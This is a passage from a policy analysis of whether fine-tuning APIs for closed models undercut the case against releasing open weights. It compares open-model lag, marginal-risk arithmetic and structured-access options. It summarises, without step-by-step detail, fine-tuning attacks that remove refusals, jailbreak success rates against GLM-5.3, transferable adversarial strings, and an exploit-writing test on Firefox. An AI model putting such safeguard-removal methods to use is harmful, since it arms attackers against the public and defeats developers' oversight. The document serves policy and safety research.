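| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro and four smaller Gemini models |

Of the three, only Google let customers tune its leading model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it released a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, later that month. Murphy and colleagues had not tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their results don't show how easily a customer could have removed its refusals.

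#### OpenAI's withdrawal

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, which will accept no new jobs from 6 January 2027. OpenAI wrote in an email that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions much better and that prompting is now "cheaper and faster", so fewer uses require fine-tuning (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). These reasons do not concern safety, so the closure is not evidence that OpenAI was responding to the published attacks.

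The withdrawal still limits what an attacker can get. OpenAI is adding no new models to the service while it winds down, according to Sawers. In May a customer complained in the company forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that the choice was limited to the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini. OpenAI had already scheduled tuned versions of o4-mini to shut down on 23 October 2026, which left GPT-4.1 as the strongest model customers could still tune.

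OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027, along with their tuned versions. A model that a customer tunes just before the January tuning deadline will therefore run for little more than a week, unless OpenAI agrees to sell that customer dedicated capacity.

#### Other hosts

Microsoft is keeping some of OpenAI's older models for longer, which gives an attacker more time with them. It accepted new customers for fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini until 31 March 2026, and it plans to keep tuned versions of GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, running until 31 March 2027.

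Google and Amazon matter more because, according to Sawers, business customers could still tune Gemini models through Google's cloud and Claude models through Amazon's in May 2026. He does not name the versions, and an attacker's choice depends heavily on them because tuning last year's Gemini would offer much less than tuning the newest one.

### How far open-weight models lag

An open-weight model is the attacker's better option if it matches the best closed model that customers can fine-tune, even if other closed models are more capable. If open-weight models are three months behind the best closed models, a host gives attackers extra capability only by offering fine-tuning on a model that is less than about three months behind.

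The best open-weight model is currently about three months behind closed models in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of leading open-weight models on an index that combines many tests and found when a publicly available closed model had first scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

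This kind of lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days came afterwards. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, but those models don't help an attacker because outsiders can't use them.

Other estimates of the general lag are similar or somewhat longer. The research group Epoch AI put it at three months on average in October 2025 and at four months in May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't access. One likely explanation is that some developers train, deliberately or not, on material resembling the public questions.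 If so, the headline figures understate the lag, and a host that lets customers tune a somewhat older closed model could still give an attacker capabilities that open-weight models lack.

The lag is also longer in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model at hacking tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested earlier open-weight models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a compatible estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

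An open-weight model six months behind closed models is still good enough for serious hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, includes an October 2026 experiment with security fixes for the web browser Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

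An attacker hardly needs to fine-tune GLM-5.3 to use it this way. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this contrast. However, Epoch AI's Firefox experiment supports their view that GLM-5.3 is highly capable.

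### The comparison in 2023, 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's general index covers the closed models that customers have been able to tune and the open-weight models of the same years. The table lists the first open-weight model on the index to match each of these closed models. Eight points on the index is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

| Tunable closed model | Score | First open-weight model to match it | Score |
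|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023 version) | 117.9 | Mixtral 8x22B (April 2024) | 121.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 117.6 | Mixtral 8x7B (December 2023) | 117.7 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 137.6 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.7 | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 148.2 |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 146.9 | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 148.2 |

The uncertainty ranges overlap in every row, so the dates when one model overtook another are approximate. The scores also come from models with their refusals intact, and removing those refusals might damage one model more than another.

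#### 2023

Tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo probably gave an attacker more than an open-weight model would have in October 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues published their attack on it. The best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index at the time, Llama 2-70B, scored 113.1, about five points below GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The difference looks much larger in another comparison. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, averaged results from four tests, with the best result of the period on each test set to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2-70B scored 39.9. By this measure, open-weight models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. But on Epoch AI's index, the open-weight Mixtral 8x7B was within 0.2 points of it in December 2023. The advantage of tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore lasted between two and nine months after the attack became public.

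#### 2025

By 2025, tuned closed models had lost most of their advantage over open-weight ones for an attacker. All seven closed models in the main experiments of *Jailbreak-Tuning* score lower on Epoch AI's index than DeepSeek-R1, which became available for anyone to download that January. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1, it was already behind an open-weight model. By July, when Murphy and colleagues warned about the "evil twin" of every tunable model, an attacker looking for general ability could already download a model at least as strong.

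This doesn't fully settle the question for 2025, because clumsy tuning could make DeepSeek-R1 stop reasoning as well as stop refusing, as happened in one of the researchers' own attempts. An attacker with little skill might have got more from GPT-4.1, which kept its general knowledge after tuning.

The gap was smallest in November 2025, when the best tunable closed models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored just under 147 and the best open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, scored 145.8. A difference of about one point is far too small to be meaningful on this index, so even modest oversight by the host would have made the open-weight model the more sensible choice for an attacker.

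#### Late 2026

Open-weight models have clearly overtaken every model that OpenAI's customers can tune. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 and leads GPT-4.1 by 14 points, and their uncertainty ranges don't overlap. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since extended the lead.

It is less certain how Google's tunable models compare with open-weight ones. If Gemini 2.5 Pro is still the best Gemini that customers can tune, open-weight models passed Google's best tunable model in January 2026. An attacker would gain most if Google now lets customers tune Gemini 4 Argon, its strongest model on Epoch AI's index in October 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Argon scored 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Fable 5.1 on the index that Raschka used. On a third index, cited in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Kimi scored 55 and both closed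 models scored 53.

Even if Google let customers tune Gemini 4 Argon, its general ability would be about the same as that of a model anyone can download. To give an attacker a clear advantage, a host would have to let customers tune a model as strong as Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI is adding no models to its tuning service. Amazon would have had to go within a year from Claude 3 Haiku, the only Claude model its customers could tune in November 2025, to Anthropic's latest.

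A tunable closed model could most plausibly still give an attacker more than an open-weight one in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in October, so a leading closed model from the summer of 2026 might well be better at hacking. If Google or Amazon lets customers tune such a model, V_c is larger than V_o for hacking, and protection depends on how well the host screens tuning jobs and monitors how customers use the tuned model.

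The lag is harder to judge in biology because the recent estimates measure general ability or hacking, and Wallace and colleagues' finding that gpt-oss and o4-mini were about equal is more than a year old. Open-weight models could be further behind in biology than in general ability if their developers filter their training data, though halving the amount of biology text made no visible difference in OpenAI's test.

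#### The cost of running an open-weight model

The best open-weight models are too large to run on an ordinary computer. An attacker can pay a company to run one (Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro), but the company can then see the prompts. To work unobserved, the attacker has to rent or buy suitable machines, which lowers V_o somewhat. This matters most to attackers with little money or technical skill, who are also the most likely to find a simple fine-tuning service attractive.

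A smaller model avoids most of that expense. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best closed models. If that still holds, an attacker with a good home computer can now run a model about as capable as the best closed models of late 2025. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, already scored higher than GPT-4.1 on Epoch AI's index.

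## What do the attacks imply for the marginal risk of releasing weights?

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights is the difference in expected harm between publishing them and keeping them private, given the other models attackers could use. Attacks on hosted fine-tuning make this difference smaller, because they show that keeping the weights private is more dangerous than many people had assumed. Some critics of restrictions conclude that governments should worry less about open weights, but the same evidence could equally lead a developer to keep its weights private and stop selling fine-tuning.

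### Five properties and six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to analyse marginal risk that many later works cite. Its 25 authors include Peter Henderson, who led the Stanford brief, and Arvind Narayanan and Seth Lazar, who, together with Kapoor, had argued that refusals do little against determined attackers. Others worked at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or distribute open-weight models.

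They begin with five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones:

- More people can get the model, because developers can't easily enforce limits on who downloads it.
- Users can customise it more, for example by fine-tuning it, compressing it or cutting parts out.
- Users can run and adapt it on their own hardware without sending data to anyone.
- The developer can't take it back.
- The developer can't see or moderate what people do with it, although a company that hosts the model for others may be able to help.

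The attack by Qi, Zeng and colleagues on GPT-3.5 Turbo appears in this list as a caveat on customisation. Kapoor and colleagues write that users can fine-tune away an open model's safety training, "though similar issues also arise when closed models can be fine tuned". The attack weakens this contrast but not the other four.

The framework then asks an analyst to take six steps for each kind of misuse:

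1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

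The GPT-3.5 attack comes up again in the fourth step, where an analyst can compare open release with the world as it is or with another baseline, such as offering the same model only through an API. Kapoor and colleagues cite the attack there as evidence that API safeguards can fail, and warn against assuming that closed releases are "intrinsically more safe". Their warning is a good reason to check the closed model's defences, but the check could still find that those defences provide substantial protection. A fair comparison also has to apply the fifth step to both kinds of release, because a host, unlike a publisher of weights, can strengthen weak defences later.

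Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of those studies incomplete. One was Seger and colleagues' 2023 discussion of cyberattacks, which Kapoor and colleagues judged to offer no evidence of marginal risk. They add that an incomplete analysis may still be right.

They also worked through two cases themselves. They found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of people made without their consent, because people had already made vast numbers of these images with open models, some of which run on a phone, while the developer of a closed image generator can enforce limits. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because they knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model and defenders could use the same tools. That February 2024 judgement looks doubtful now that the open-weight GLM-5.3 has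 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks in a test.

They observed that a host may struggle to tell a criminal looking for software flaws from a company checking its own code, since both send much the same requests. That observation has held up better. Monitoring therefore gives a closed model a smaller advantage in cybersecurity than in sexual imagery, where harmful requests are easier to recognise. So the effect of hosted fine-tuning on marginal risk also has to be assessed separately for each kind of misuse.

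### The subtraction

The calculation itself is simple:

marginal risk of opening = risk with open weights − risk in the baseline.

Suppose a developer has a model that no open-weight model can match. The numbers below are invented and represent the expected harm per year from one kind of misuse, depending on what the developer does.

| Developer's choice | Expected harm | What opening the weights instead would add |
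|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights private and offer no fine-tuning | 10 | 90 |
| Keep the weights private and sell fine-tuning | 40 | 60 |
| Publish the weights | 100 | – |

If the developer sells fine-tuning, the marginal risk of publishing the weights falls from 90 to 60, but only because the closed model becomes more dangerous. The open model is as dangerous as before, so it would be odd to count the fall as good news.

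The same point holds for any numbers. Let O be the risk with open weights, C the risk of the closed model without fine-tuning, and f the risk that fine-tuning adds. Then

O − (C + f) = (O − C) − f.

Attacks on fine-tuning APIs show that f is above zero, but not how large it is, because that also depends on how often hosts catch attackers and how quickly they respond. Anyone who says that a tunable closed model carries the same risk as an open one is claiming that f equals O − C, which is 90 in this example.

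There are reasons to expect O to stay well above C + f even if refusals are equally easy to remove from open and hosted models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that one skilled team can strip an open model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download without any skill. On a hosted service, each attacker has to get a fine-tuning job past the host's checks or share somebody else's account, and a shared account full of harmful requests is easier to notice.

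Attackers can also use an open model to attack other companies' closed models. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to generate strings of characters that bypassed refusals. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard. O should therefore include some harm that attackers do with models the developer never published.

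#### Differences, ratios and small steps

Fine-tuning access can appear to reduce the marginal risk of releasing weights by different amounts, depending on whether that risk is stated as a ratio or a difference. In the example, opening the weights multiplies the harm by ten if the closed model has no fine-tuning and by two and a half if it does. Fine-tuning access therefore reduces the ratio by three quarters but the added harm by only a third. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

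Marginal risk can also mislead when a developer acts in stages. Suppose a rule allows any change that adds no more than 60 to the level of harm. The developer starts selling fine-tuning, which adds 30, and a year later publishes the weights, which adds 60. Both changes pass. If the developer had published the weights at the start, that change would have added 90 and failed, although the final level of harm is 100 either way.

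The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 warned about this kind of slow accumulation and argued that companies or regulators first need a stable limit on tolerable risk. If the limit on total risk were 50, the developer in the example could sell fine-tuning but not publish the weights, whatever order it tried.

### If an equal open model is already public

The result changes if another company has already published an equally capable model. The figures in the table below are again invented. Each is the total expected harm from models this capable, including the one already public.

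| Situation | Closed, no fine-tuning | Closed, with fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No equal open model exists | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| An equal open model exists and every attacker would use it | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| An equal open model exists but some attackers would not use it | 100 | 104 | 110 |

In the middle row, releasing the weights adds no marginal risk, whether or not customers can fine-tune the closed model. A developer in this position can argue for release by pointing to the existing open model, without citing the fine-tuning attacks. Many developers are now in roughly this position for general ability, since only the newest closed models are ahead of the best open-weight one.

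Zero is probably too low, however. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined a similar argument, that a company can weaken its safeguards without adding risk once a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker ones. For misuse, the argument holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. The researchers thought the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. They also expected switching from a closed model to an open one to be relatively hard, which is one reason the hosted fine-tuning service in the bottom row still adds a little harm.

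An attacker who already runs one open model can switch to another more easily, so the argument is stronger for a second open release than for a fine-tuning service. It is weak for accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous health advice, because these increase as more people use unsafe models.

#### Which baseline to choose

A company's estimate of marginal risk can vary greatly with the baseline it chooses. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available. It reports that developers are inconsistent about which they use.

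Suppose the first kind of baseline gives a harm of 5. In the middle row of the table, AI models have together added 95, but the latest release has added nothing. A government that is told only how much harm the latest model adds each time a company releases one could approve every release without noticing their combined harm.

A closed model is an especially unstable baseline for marginal risk because its host can withdraw it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this point and warns that comparing each new open release with existing models could let total risk grow exponentially. If a developer had published a model's weights in 2025 on the grounds that criminals could already fine-tune GPT-4.1, that justification would expire in January 2027, when OpenAI shuts down the fine-tuned versions, but the published weights would still be in circulation.

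The reasoning can also become circular. A publisher of weights can justify release by pointing to hosts that screen fine-tuning badly, and those hosts can justify their poor screening by saying that attackers can download an open model anyway. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models when assessing marginal risk. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. But OpenAI must judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition slows the decline in safeguards but doesn't stop it, because the other developer may relax its own again.

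#### The baselines for gpt-oss

When Wallace and colleagues tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, they put more emphasis on comparing it with existing technology than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because the company would have few ways to intervene after publishing the weights.

OpenAI used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse as an upper limit on what an attacker might get from the closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. This assumes that o3's refusals provide no protection, which makes the closed model look as dangerous as possible and releasing gpt-oss look less risky by comparison. But OpenAI's finding of "minimal marginal risk" rested on the comparison with other open-weight models, so it doesn't depend on whether a closed model's safeguards survive fine-tuning.

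### A risk the host can still reduce

NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of its July 2024 report on open weights, accepts that customers can attack closed models through fine-tuning. But it says hosts can respond by moderating the data customers send and mixing safety examples into the training. These methods "do not reliably work" once the weights are public, because whoever fine-tunes the model can leave them out.

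In terms of the subtraction, NTIA's answer is that a host can reduce f but nobody can do much about O. That is correct about who has control, but it is little help in estimating f in practice, and the attacks of 2025 and 2026 succeeded on services that were already screening data. NTIA itself wrote that researchers had a limited understanding of how well different safeguards work, and that the protections available to closed models "might end up providing significant additional protection". It also left open how the risk of jailbreaking future closed models for help with weapons would compare with the risk of modifying open ones.

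Mixing in ten safety examples restored refusals in Guo and colleagues' small model after harmless fine-tuning. Someone who designs a file to defeat refusals would be harder to stop this way, so the method probably protects better against accidental damage than against deliberate attacks.

#### Irreversible release

Seger and colleagues put more weight on what happens when a developer discovers its own mistake. They write that open release has no "undo" function, and that people who want to exploit a flaw have every reason to ignore the corrected version.

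A single-year comparison leaves this out. Suppose the host in the first example sells fine-tuning for two years, then stops after realising that attackers are using it. Over five years, the closed model causes 40 + 40 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 110 units of harm, and the open one causes 500. Releasing the weights therefore adds 390 units, compared with 300 if the host had sold fine-tuning for all five years.

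The calculation assumes that nobody else publishes the weights of an equally capable model in those five years, which is unrealistic at the current pace. If another company does so after three months, total harm reaches 100 a year from then on whatever this developer does. Opening the weights then only brings the harm forward by three months, which adds 15 units if the closed model allows fine-tuning and 22.5 if it doesn't. With a lag this short, the timing of the other company's release affects the result much more than the closed model's fine-tuning policy. Seger and colleagues' argument is therefore most convincing for models that open-weight developers will not match soon, and for dangerous abilities that people discover only after release.

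#### How much easier it is to remove safeguards

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, agree that safeguards are much easier to remove from open models than from closed ones. They describe seven levels of access, from models that outsiders can't use at all to models published with their data and code. A model that customers can fine-tune through an API is at the fourth level and counts as closed, along with models that nobody outside the company can train. The comparison may therefore be true of most closed models but overstate the protection of those that customers can fine-tune.

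The same difficulty affects some of the evidence about open models. Casper and colleagues write that open-weight models face powerful tampering threats in addition to jailbreaks. In a footnote, they say that several of the papers they cite for this demonstrated the attacks through fine-tuning APIs. Those experiments are good evidence that training can remove refusals, but poor evidence of a difference between open and closed models, because the researchers attacked closed ones.

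Bengio and colleagues say the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, and they don't conclude that developers should keep all weights private. They also consider marginal risk hard to estimate and warn that small increases can compound over successive releases.

#### A publisher of open weights on lower thresholds

In November 2026 Z.ai, a company that publishes open-weight models, accepted much of this case. Tse and colleagues wrote a framework for Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. They acknowledge that fine-tuning APIs make the contrast between open and closed models "less clean in practice", but still recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because the publisher of an open-weight model can't choose who uses it. This would constrain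 Z.ai's own releases, so it is harder to dismiss as self-serving than the same advice from a company that sells only closed models.

However, their method of comparison gives a closed model's refusals too much credit if customers can fine-tune the model. They would judge an open model by the most harmful version that a well-resourced attacker could produce from it, but a closed model by how it behaves with its refusals and monitoring in place. A consistent test would remove the refusals from both models and leave the monitoring on the closed one.

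Tse and colleagues also want the strictest checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and only standard checks for those that match them. Whether that is strict enough depends on what attackers can get from the closed models. If a leading closed model has effective safeguards and its customers can't fine-tune it, an open model that matches it could be the first to give attackers that level of help without refusals.

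### Moving the risk elsewhere

Gomes doubts that restrictions on open weights reduce risk, both because they leave fine-tuning untouched and because they push users away from oversight. If governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, he expects users to turn to informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled hardware. If he is right, the baseline risk with weights kept closed is higher than it seems, because some people who can't download the restricted model will find another one.

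This argument has little to do with the GPT-3.5 attack and would still hold if every host stopped offering fine-tuning. Gomes's evidence for it is indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips despite American export controls, and a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees used prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions on AI, but they don't measure how many criminals would find an equally useful model if a particular developer kept its weights private. The subtraction requires that number, which is probably high when good substitutes are public and low when the model is much better than any public one.

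He also worries about who loses from restrictions. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the graphics chips that AI needs. Other countries can download a smaller open model and adapt it, but most could not train their own. Hosted fine-tuning replaces only part of this benefit of open weights, because the customer still depends on a foreign company and sends it data.

Gomes identifies a gap in the regulation of fine-tuning. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification is significant, and removing refusals takes too little computation to count as significant. But his remedy may have the same gap. Under the first rule he proposes for AI chips, training runs above a set amount of computation would be recorded, and a ten-example fine-tuning job would fall under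 almost any practical threshold.

His claim that the vulnerability affects "most commercial offerings" also doesn't hold for the strongest models, which most companies keep off their fine-tuning services.

### Open the weights or restrict fine-tuning?

If a closed model is more dangerous than people thought, a developer can respond by publishing the weights, on the grounds that this now adds less risk, or by restricting fine-tuning, which removes the extra risk. The developer can't choose between these on marginal risk alone. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework doesn't weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks, or account for the downsides of keeping it private.

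The next table adds invented benefits to the harms from the first example, measured in the same units.

| Developer's choice | Benefit | Harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, no fine-tuning | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Closed, with fine-tuning | 65 | 40 | 25 |
| Open weights | 130 | 100 | 30 |

The developer would do better to withdraw fine-tuning and keep the weights private than to publish them. Publishing looks like the better choice in the last two rows, at 30 against 25, only because that comparison uses a weak baseline and leaves out the option of fixing it.

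If open weights brought a benefit of 145 instead of 130, publishing them would be the best of the three choices. This would be true even if nobody had ever attacked a fine-tuning API, because publishing would also be better than offering the closed model without fine-tuning.

The attacks therefore support publishing the weights only if three further conditions hold. First, the extra benefits of open weights must exceed the remaining marginal risk, O − C − f. Second, restricting fine-tuning must be impractical, or the loss to honest customers must outweigh the harm it prevents. If restricting fine-tuning is practical and leaves people better off, the developer should use the closed model without fine-tuning as the baseline, and the attacks then don't affect the comparison. Third, if there is a limit on total harm, the open model must stay within it.

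Restricting fine-tuning seems practical for a company's own models, since OpenAI is already closing its fine-tuning service. A government might find it harder, because it would have to persuade or compel every host that offers a similarly capable model.

The case for restricting fine-tuning also rests on three assumptions. The first is that the harm prevented exceeds the loss to honest customers (30 against 15 in the table). The second is that a better filter or stricter identity checks could not prevent most of that harm with smaller losses. The third is that attackers have no equivalent alternative. If an equally capable open model is public and every attacker would use it, closing the fine-tuning service prevents no harm and still deprives customers of a useful product.

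Given that last premise, the attacks matter most for closed models that are clearly ahead of the open ones. For those models, both f and the marginal risk of publishing the weights can be large. A developer worried about one has reason to worry about the other, and may decide both to keep the weights private and to withhold fine-tuning until open-weight models catch up.

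## Should structured access include fine-tuning?

Structured access relies on controlling both how people use a model and how they change it, the two kinds of control that Shevlane described. Of the services a host can sell while keeping the weights, fine-tuning most weakens its control over how people change the model. Yet researchers outside the AI companies want to fine-tune closed-weight models, partly to find out how dangerous those models are. To stop attackers, a host could refuse fine-tuning to everyone, but that would also shut out people who might find the model's weaknesses before attackers do.

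### What researchers asked for

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, divided access into five kinds: sending prompts and reading the answers, fine-tuning, inspecting a model's internals, modifying them, and getting background information such as details of the training data. They then examined how models were used in 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers.

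Researchers' access to models depended heavily on where they worked. Of 37 papers from companies, 26 relied on internal access to models, compared with one of 18 academic papers. About three quarters of the 19 papers on alignment (making models act as their users intend) involved fine-tuning. All 19 used either in-house or downloadable models, and none used an API.

Seven interviewees, all at universities, told Bucknall and Trager that their choice of projects depended largely on what access they had to models. One wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, but said that without a practical way to fine-tune, they "basically won't be able to do the project". For this researcher, fine-tuning the largest downloadable models was too expensive and complicated. Researchers who evaluate models also wanted fine-tuning access because some abilities appear only after fine-tuning.

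Bucknall and Trager proposed that companies build a "research API" offering at least supervised fine-tuning, with clear documentation of how the training works. Trusted researchers who could show they needed more flexible options would get them. The API would also show the probabilities behind a model's answers, provide related models for comparison and keep old versions running so that others could repeat experiments. Bucknall and Trager left out access to weights and internal state, which they considered too sensitive.

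Part of this case has weakened since 2023. Interviewees complained that the best downloadable models were far behind the closed ones, but that gap is now much smaller, and services such as Tinker let researchers fine-tune models without their own hardware. Researchers can often answer general questions about fine-tuning by using open-weight models. But experiments on those models can't show whether a particular closed model's safeguards survive fine-tuning, or what that model could do without them.

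### Fine-tuning as a safety test

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) addresses that narrower need. It describes three levels of access for outside evaluators, each including everything in the level before. The levels also cover how much a company tells evaluators and how much time they get, but the table lists only what evaluators can do with the model.

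| Level | What evaluators can do | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send prompts, read the model's reasoning, use versions without refusal training, switch off classifiers | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Fine-tune on any data, see the probabilities of output tokens, see how the classifiers respond | Large jumps in capability |
| 3 | Write the loss function, read and change the internal state, examine the classifiers directly | Still larger jumps, or a release decision that depends on the results |

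An evaluator who can only send prompts may conclude that a model lacks an ability when it only needed a better prompt. Fine-tuning gives a more reliable estimate of the most a model can do. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning access especially valuable if customers can also tune the model, since the evaluator should then test the versions customers could create.

However, at the first level the company already gives evaluators a version of the model that never had refusal training, so they don't need fine-tuning just to remove refusals. Fine-tuning can still bring out abilities that prompting misses, and it lets evaluators check whether the company's own fine-tuning service would stop an attacker.

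Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest evaluator could use a model without refusals in a cyberattack, and that a leaked dataset or method for getting past safeguards could help others. They still think the second level is "clearly within reach" for leading companies, because contracts and technical controls can deal with most of the remaining risk. Their main evidence is that companies have provided several elements of that level before, including fine-tuning on custom data. They know of no outside evaluator who has had third-level access to a closed-weight model.

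Safety evaluators may need unfiltered fine-tuning. To learn whether a tuned model could help someone make a weapon, an evaluator may have to train it on exactly the material that a public service ought to reject. Better screening makes a public service less useful for this kind of test, so it is hard for one service to serve both ordinary customers and safety evaluators.

### Four options

A company can sell fine-tuning to everyone and screen the jobs, sell it only on weaker models, restrict it to vetted users, or stop offering it, but each option has drawbacks.

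| Who can fine-tune | Cost to customers | Cost to researchers | Cost to security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with screening | The host reads their data and wrongly rejects some jobs | Screening blocks tests that need harmful data | Attackers can keep trying, and some will succeed |
| Everyone, but only on weaker models | They can't tune the best models | They can't study abilities that only the best models have | Little, if an equally useful open-weight model exists |
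| Vetted users only | Delay and paperwork, and some small firms may not qualify | The company may choose who tests its models | Stolen accounts and dishonest users |
| Nobody | They lose the product | They lose a direct way to test how the model changes with training | None from fine-tuning, but attackers can still use open-weight models |

#### Everyone, with screening

The case for broad access rests on what people would lose without it. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, point out that limits on fine-tuning could most hurt speakers of languages that are scarce in a model's training data, because fine-tuning can improve the model's performance in those languages. They also suggest fine-tuning APIs, which a company can shut down if problems arise, as a way to support uses that might otherwise require publishing the weights.

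A company can't undo the harm attackers do before it closes the service, though, so its screening matters a lot. So far, companies' screening and researchers' experimental audits have both missed many attacks.

Kembery and colleagues recommend that companies commit in advance to offering a form of access only if a proper review finds the risk low. For fine-tuning, the review would have to test known attacks on the company's own service, with its screening switched on. OpenAI, Google and Amazon could have learned from such tests that these attacks could stop the models they were selling from refusing harmful requests. The companies might still have judged the risk low, but only because the models were too weak to be dangerous or because attackers had good alternatives.

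#### Weaker models only

A company that restricts fine-tuning to its weaker models should compare them with the best open-weight models, which attackers can already download, and not just with its own flagship. It also has to compare them separately in each dangerous subject. Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability, so a four-month-old closed model might look safe to offer based on a general index but still be more useful to a hacker than any model they could download.

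Customers may not lose much from such a delay. OpenAI said it closed its own service because newer models need less tuning, and many businesses want to tune a small, cheap model anyway. Researchers lose more. Seven of Bucknall and Trager's twelve interviewees mentioned abilities that appear in large models but not small ones, which researchers can study only in the most capable models.

Withholding fine-tuning access also limits what the public can learn about safeguards. Outsiders can test fine-tuning attacks only on the models that hosts let them tune, so the published evidence on OpenAI's service stops at GPT-4.1. Nobody outside the companies can check whether refusals in the newest closed models are harder to remove unless a company gives at least some researchers fine-tuning access to its strongest models.

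#### Vetted users

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, studied the security of this kind of arrangement with support from Google. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), used workshops and consultations with 39 experts to rate the risks of different kinds of access. It rated the ability to change a model, which includes fine-tuning, as the most dangerous kind, with a "high" risk of tampering with the model, bypassing its safeguards, using it to cause harm and keeping access after permission has expired.

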